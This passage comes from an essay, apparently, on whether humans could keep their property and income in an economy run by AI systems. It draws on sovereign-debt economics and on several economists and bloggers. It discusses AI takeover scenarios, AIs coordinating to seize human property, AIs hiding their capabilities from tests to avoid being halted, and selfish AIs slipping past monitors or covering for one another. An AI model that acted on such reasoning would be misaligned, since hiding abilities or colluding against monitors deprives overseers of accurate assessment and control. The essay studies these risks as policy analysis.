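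People treat some thefts as special cases. In the 1970s, for example, banks kept lending to developing countries while some of those countries were seizing foreign oil fields. Assadi cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, whose lines about failing to speak out begin "first they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it targeted Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a warning that a persecution may not stop where its supporters expect. But Niemöller didn't see the danger in time, and AIs could make the same mistake.

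### Could AIs do without a shared rule?

Property rights are useful partly because people can't read each other's minds. We judge whether a stranger will rob us by how he has treated others. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest. The AIs might also build a new AI together to represent their joint interests. An AI that could check another AI's intentions directly would not need to judge it by how it had treated humans.

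Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate that well. Economists who study bargaining give two main reasons why even perfectly rational parties fail to reach a deal. A party may be unable to prove how strong it is without giving away an advantage (hidden information), or unable to bind itself to keep the agreement later (commitment). More intelligence doesn't automatically solve either problem. AIs could show each other their internal workings, but today's AIs are built on neural networks, which are hard to understand even with full access to them. If two AIs built a third to enforce their agreement, one of them could hide a flaw in the enforcer.

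This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIs will act as a single agent. But AIs wouldn't need perfect coordination to rob humans, as long as they could trust one another not to rob each other next. They might manage that with fairly crude methods, such as each posting collateral that it would lose if it cheated.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI, or one closely coordinated group, quickly overtakes the rest of the world. It wouldn't need anyone else's work, and it would have nobody left to frighten by seizing property. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is quite plausible. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%, because he thinks a fixed supply of chips and data would slow it down. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement in about the same range if governments adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice as high if they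 don't.

### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often strong societies have taken everything from weak ones. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols are said to have planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax its people instead. But conquerors often spared their subjects because they could tax people's work or rule through local leaders, and humans who did no work would have less to offer AI systems.

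Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the most plausible case in which total seizure was rational for those who carried it out. British settlers killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors to an island settlement, where most of them died. Assadi thinks the case of AIs and humans would be different, because in Tasmania the gap in technology was enormous from first contact and the settlers and Tasmanians had never lived under the same property law. When Filan said that the gap between AIs and humans would eventually be just as large, Assadi answered that by then they would have shared a legal system for a long time.

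The history of the Cherokees suggests that a shared legal system may not be enough to protect property. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted American methods of farming and government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but the government still removed them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi calls the removal irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the wars that followed were costly. But white Americans didn't conclude that their own farms were next. The removal made other Native Americans more afraid, because they could see that they were in the same position as the Cherokees.

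Filan pointed out that countries have often taken some but not all of another people's property, and asked whether Assadi expected this to happen to humans. Assadi thought it much more likely if humans denied AIs property rights. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to teach Native Americans to farm more intensively, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to press them to sell the rest. Assadi considers that policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. A comparable policy towards humans might be a special tax on income from property that the owner hadn't earned by working. Few working AIs would have reason to object to it, and a government could raise it gradually.

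A small seizure could also lead to larger ones. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property, and that others would have less reason to hold back once one had begun. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system. He expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. He also expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions.

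The prospect of a destructive war could deter AIs from attacking without protecting most of what humans own. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so humans could hold out for at least that much in a peaceful settlement. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from fighting and humans only 4%. Both sides would still do better to avoid a war, but humans might have to settle for little more than 4%.

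## Which reasons for repayment would protect human claims on an AI-run economy

Humans who couldn't win a war against AI systems might still keep their property if the AIs would lose more by taking it than they would gain. This is the self-enforcement condition for a sovereign debt, $R \le L$, applied to dividends and rent. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result.

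### How large a human share would be safe

Suppose humans receive a share $h$ of all income each year. If AI systems seize it, other owners take fright and invest less, so total output falls by a fraction $c$ for $T$ years and then recovers. The AIs discount future income at a rate $r$. They gain $h$ every year for ever and lose $c$ every year for $T$ years, so they come out behind if

$$h < c\,(1 - e^{-rT})$$

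| Assumptions | Largest safe human share |
|---|---|
| Output falls 20% for ten years, discount rate 5% | 7.9% |
| Same, but the loss is permanent | 20% |
| Same as the first row, but discount rate 15% | 15.5% |
| Same as the first row, but discount rate 1% | 1.9% |
| Same as the first row, but output falls only 2% | 0.8% |

The limit is low because the AIs keep the seized income for ever, while the damage is temporary. Even an 80% fall in output, like that in Russian industry under war communism, would protect a share of only about 31% if it lasted ten years. Growth lowers the limit further, because $r$ is the discount rate minus the growth rate. An economy that grows 4% a year, with a discount rate of 5%, belongs in the 1% row.

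In the last row of the table, AIs can seize human property without making other owners fear that they are next, as critics of Assadi's argument expect. Almost nothing humans own is safe in that case. Humans would also start far above every limit in the table, since they own nearly everything today. But a small share could be plenty. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 8% of it would be eight times the world's present income.

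A patient AI is more dangerous in this calculation, but Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, concludes that patience makes an AI less dangerous. He imagines an AI too strong for anyone to punish, which can either take everything humans make or tax them. Suppose it could take 100 this year but only 10 a year afterwards, because humans would produce less, or it could collect a tax of 40 every year. It would choose the tax if it valued next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient.

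The two results differ because humans in Thompson's model make the goods that the AI wants, and theft permanently discourages them. Shares and land, however, keep producing income after they are seized. A more patient AI would therefore be less likely to steal from people who work, but more likely to seize the property of people who live on what they own.

### Credit

Bulow and Rogoff's savings objection applies to human investors too. A threat to stop lending would protect them only if an AI-run economy needed more savings than it could generate itself.

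An AI-run economy might badly need human investment at first. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as computers and robots will be the scarce input. The owners of that capital would eventually receive nearly all income. But AI systems that earned their own income could build the next data centre with their profits instead of human investment.

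Suppose AI-run firms pay human shareholders 8 a year and the shareholders reinvest 5. If the firms stop paying, they keep the 8 and lose only the 5 in reinvestment. People who live on their dividends always take out more than they put back, so a threat to stop investing can't protect them by itself.

Thompson also suggests that people facing an AI that will deal with them only once could produce just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. This resembles credit, with the AI as the lender. It works for people whose labor the AI wants, but a retired shareholder has no future output to withhold.

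### Control of chips, power and courts

The hedge fund NML collected from Argentina because a New York court controlled the firms that handled Argentina's payments. Humans would need similar control over something that AIs couldn't easily replace, such as chip factories, power stations or courts whose orders AIs still obeyed.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much control would be enough. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about humans leaves them better off than they were before AI only if

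$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma$$

Here $x_h$ is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before, and $1-\theta$ is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human help. The damage humans could do if bargaining failed is $\gamma$, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. In Mohseni's worked example, if AI made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, humans would need 5% of them. An AI that would lose 3% of its output without human help and another 1% to sabotage would have no reason to leave them that much.

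The same threat also matters less as the AI economy grows. If humans could destroy a trillion dollars of output a year, that would be 10% of a ten-trillion-dollar economy but only 0.1% of one a hundred times larger. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that human leverage will shrink in this way. Humans might keep finding new tasks that AIs need them for.

Control of a scarce input protects the people who control it. But Mohseni shows that if several similar groups can supply the same input, they bid the price down until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A country with the only advanced chip factories could bargain well, but a pensioner in another country would depend on the chip-making country's generosity.

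Humans must also be willing to carry out a threat. Thompson points out that people won't punish a theft if punishing it would harm them more than the theft did. Humans might therefore be unwilling to cut the power to data centres once hospitals and food deliveries depended on them.

Humans could instead threaten to halt the development of any AI that became too capable, but that would give capable AIs a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose continued development is worth 100 to an AI and tests would catch it hiding its abilities 30% of the time. In Mohseni's model, it hides them whenever it would lose less than 70 by doing so, as long as capable AIs are rare enough that humans wouldn't halt every system. Even an AI that cared about humans might do this, so catching one wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

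### Owning the same assets

Foreign bondholders get some protection when a country's own banks hold the same bonds, because those banks tend to lend less in a default. Human shareholders might get similar protection if AI systems, or people the AIs relied on, owned shares in the same companies. A company that stopped all dividends would then hurt those other shareholders too.

The protection depends on whether the AIs can treat human shareholders differently from AI shareholders. If AIs announced that they would cancel human-held shares, humans could try to sell their shares to AIs first, as in Broner, Martin and Ventura's argument about resale. But a government that can cancel shares can also forbid the sale, or cancel any share that a human owned on the day of the announcement.

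Some proposals for AI property would do little to create common holdings. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs should own their own weights (the numbers that training produces and which determine how a model behaves) and the computing power they need to exist. It predicts that rival AIs will value this legal order because it protects them from each other. But these AIs could defend everyone's right to weights and computing power without defending anyone's right to a rented house or a pension. Governments have made a similar distinction by defaulting only on bonds governed by foreign law.

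*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AIs would run and humans would own. It accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources, but argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. Humans and AIs would be tied to the same company, but an AI manager without shares would lose nothing when the human shareholders did, so the AI would need a stake of its own.

Universal basic capital, a policy that gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, has a similar difficulty. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality permanently, because the payments would grow with the capital stock. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings, or a few owners would end up with them again. But a share that only humans can hold and nobody can sell is the easiest kind for AIs to cancel without worrying each other.

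### Votes

Stasavage found that Europe's self-governing cities borrowed more cheaply when the merchants who owned their debt held most council seats. Humans in an AI-run economy could similarly vote to protect their income if elected governments still controlled the police, the tax office and the AIs.

The blogger Rudolf L doubts that states would have much reason to listen to their citizens. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argues, governments have gained from educating people and letting them prosper, because rich and free workforces made their countries strong. Workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. If AIs did the work and the fighting, governments could ignore both groups without becoming weaker.

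*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, compares this future with rentier states, which live on oil instead of their citizens' taxes. It recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It also wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens without needing their taxes. Rudolf L's best case resembles Norway, where oil money reaches everyone, but is richer and more unequal. However, oil states still need soldiers and officials, and their rulers can fear a revolt.

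Many people may have gained the vote because elites feared revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that an elite's promise to share its wealth isn't believable once the danger of revolution has passed. Elites therefore made the promise permanent by extending the vote and writing social rights into constitutions. Extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 tended to follow signs of revolutionary danger. This is a reason to secure rights early, but it doesn't show whether they would last if revolt became impossible.

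Scott Alexander is more hopeful in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to Rudolf L. He thinks several AI companies, or many smaller institutions, might balance one another so that nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. The government might also control powerful AIs itself. Ordinary democratic rules would then continue, which he considers pretty likely. He suggests that governments check now whether AI models are instructed to obey the company or the state if the two disagree. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to a similar scenario by arguing that voters who contribute to neither the economy nor the army are unlikely to remain a main source of power.

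Alexander's argument is plausible if AIs do what their human owners or governments tell them. But if AIs have their own goals, a balance among AI companies won't keep humans in charge.

Working elections would also protect humans as a group better than they would protect each person's property. Alexander expects voters to tax immortal plutocrats heavily. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality once AI does all the work. A large shareholder might keep his wealth safe from AIs but lose much of it to taxes that other people vote for.

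### When the human contribution is sunk

Like the oil companies in Venezuela's Orinoco Belt, humans may lose bargaining power as they build an AI-run economy. They are supplying the training data, factories, electricity contracts and laws that AI systems need, and they can't take most of these back.

If human investors followed Thomas and Worrall's strategy of starting small, they would build the AI economy in stages and give AIs a growing stake in it, so the human share would fall by design. That may be better than losing the share in one seizure, but it is hard to build slowly when companies and countries are racing each other.

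Mohseni reaches a related conclusion using a two-period model in which humans can stop the transition to more powerful AI after the first period, and do so if they expect worse terms in the second. Stopping can leave both sides worse off, but an AI could prevent this if it were able to bind itself to a fair split in the second period. He argues that humans should build any such commitment while they can still stop the transition, because they would negotiate a later one from a weaker position. The commitment would also have to hold against an AI that may be cleverer than whoever enforces it.

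### Losing the claims slowly

Humans could lose most of their share of the economy without any seizure. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares them to Europe's landed aristocracies, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when industrialization began. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocracies had at most a minor role, and in many countries they declined peacefully.

Millidge thinks the form of capital changed too fast for landowners. Land had been the safe investment, but the high returns were in factories and railways, often in new firms that grew from their own profits and didn't need a landowner's money. Landowners couldn't buy a little of everything, and investors today can't either, because many of the fastest-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel also note that the best returns are moving to private markets. Investors who do buy into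 private companies depend on managers who know far more about the business than they do.

Even small losses to newcomers add up. If 1% of the old owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the old owners have half their original share after 69 rounds. If 50% passes in each round, they have about 3% of it after five. If humans start out owning everything, and their wealth grows 10% a year while the whole economy grows 20%, after 20 years they would be nearly seven times richer but own only about 18% of the economy.

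The example of the aristocracies only partly supports Millidge's argument. In Britain, cheap American grain cut farm rents from the 1870s, and later governments taxed large inheritances, so trade and voters caused some of the decline that Millidge attributes to investment. Many noble families also stayed rich. Millidge expects that humans could live far better than today even as their share shrinks towards zero.

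His argument also needs AIs to keep what they earn. If AIs own nothing, the newcomers' profits go to other humans. Even if AIs can own property, anyone can copy a useful one, and competition between the copies might keep their pay close to the cost of running them. Faithful AI advisers would also help human owners find good investments and monitor managers. Rudolf L expects the reverse problem, in which the people who own capital when AI replaces labour stay on top permanently because nobody else can work their way up.

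A falling share could even make human property safer from seizure. Mowshowitz likewise expects AIs to coordinate against human owners if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough. The most dangerous years would be those before the share becomes small. In the example with growth of 10% and 20%, humans would reach the 8% limit after about 29 years, when they would be roughly 16 times richer than at the start.

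Rule changes could move wealth faster than investment does. For example, a company can sell new shares to its AI managers at a discount. Suppose the company is worth $100 and humans own 60 of its 100 shares. If it sells 100 new shares to the managers at half price, the value of the human holding falls from $60 to $45. Host governments have similarly used taxes and permits to take value from the owners of foreign mines.

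A land tax could dispossess humans without mentioning them. In an online discussion about property after AI, one commenter asked how he could afford to keep his flat if AIs taxed land according to its most valuable use, since several hundred server racks would fit inside it. If each rack could earn 1,000 dollars a year for the site, 300 racks would support a tax of up to 300,000 dollars a year. Another commenter replied that people could buy index funds or gold, which would rise in value with the economy and cover the tax. He also thought AIs would hold back from robbing humans for fear of being robbed next.

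Index funds would help people who own a lot of them. A land tax would frighten AIs less than a seizure would, because they would pay the same tax as humans for the same land, and those that used land well would have nothing to fear from it. For a land tax, $c$ in the seizure calculation would be close to zero.

Transfers can also shrink relative to the economy. Growiec and colleagues note that a basic income fixed in money terms soon becomes irrelevant as the economy grows. A payment equal to 10% of average income would be about 0.01% after average income had doubled ten times. They recommend tying the payment to income from capital, though owners of capital would have reason to lobby against that. In their "dual human–TAI economy", the human share gradually vanishes even though AIs respect human property while accumulating their own capital.

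### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A state that defaults usually still needs things from abroad, as Mexico needed food in the 1980s, but an AI-run economy might need nothing that humans make.

Foreign investors also have their own governments, which can send diplomats, withhold aid or impose sanctions. Humans could count on such help only from a government that didn't depend on the AIs it was trying to discipline. If the AI economy covered the whole world, people would have no foreign court to sue in and no other country to move to. Thompson thinks rival AIs might compete for people by taking less from them, but they would compete only for people who produced something.

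A London bondholder still has a house and a job if Argentina defaults. Humans would live inside the economy that owed them money and depend on it for food and energy, so a breakdown could leave them worse off than if they had never made the bargain. Mohseni accepts Matthew Barnett's reply that an AI with no need of humans may also have little reason to harm them. If it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, humans would keep what they had before. But they would lose out if it wanted the same land, power and minerals, even if it only outbid them.

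Politicians who decide whether to default can lose an election, and they may care about their country's standing abroad. An AI might have no career to lose, and if its goal has no limit, it could always find a use for more resources. Mohseni concedes that economic growth would make supporting humans take only a small share of resources, but says this gives an AI that doesn't care about humans no reason to support them.

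Humans have one advantage over foreign lenders, who never got to choose what a government cared about. AI developers can try to train systems that value human welfare. In Mohseni's model, humans have to rely on those values once they have no leverage left to bargain with, but generous AIs then face competition from selfish ones, which keep more resources and spread faster. If generous AIs leave humans 5% of their resources, and monitors catch a selfish AI 10% of the time, the penalty has to be at least half of what it owns to offset that advantage. The monitors would also have to be independent, since selfish AIs might overlook each other's thefts.
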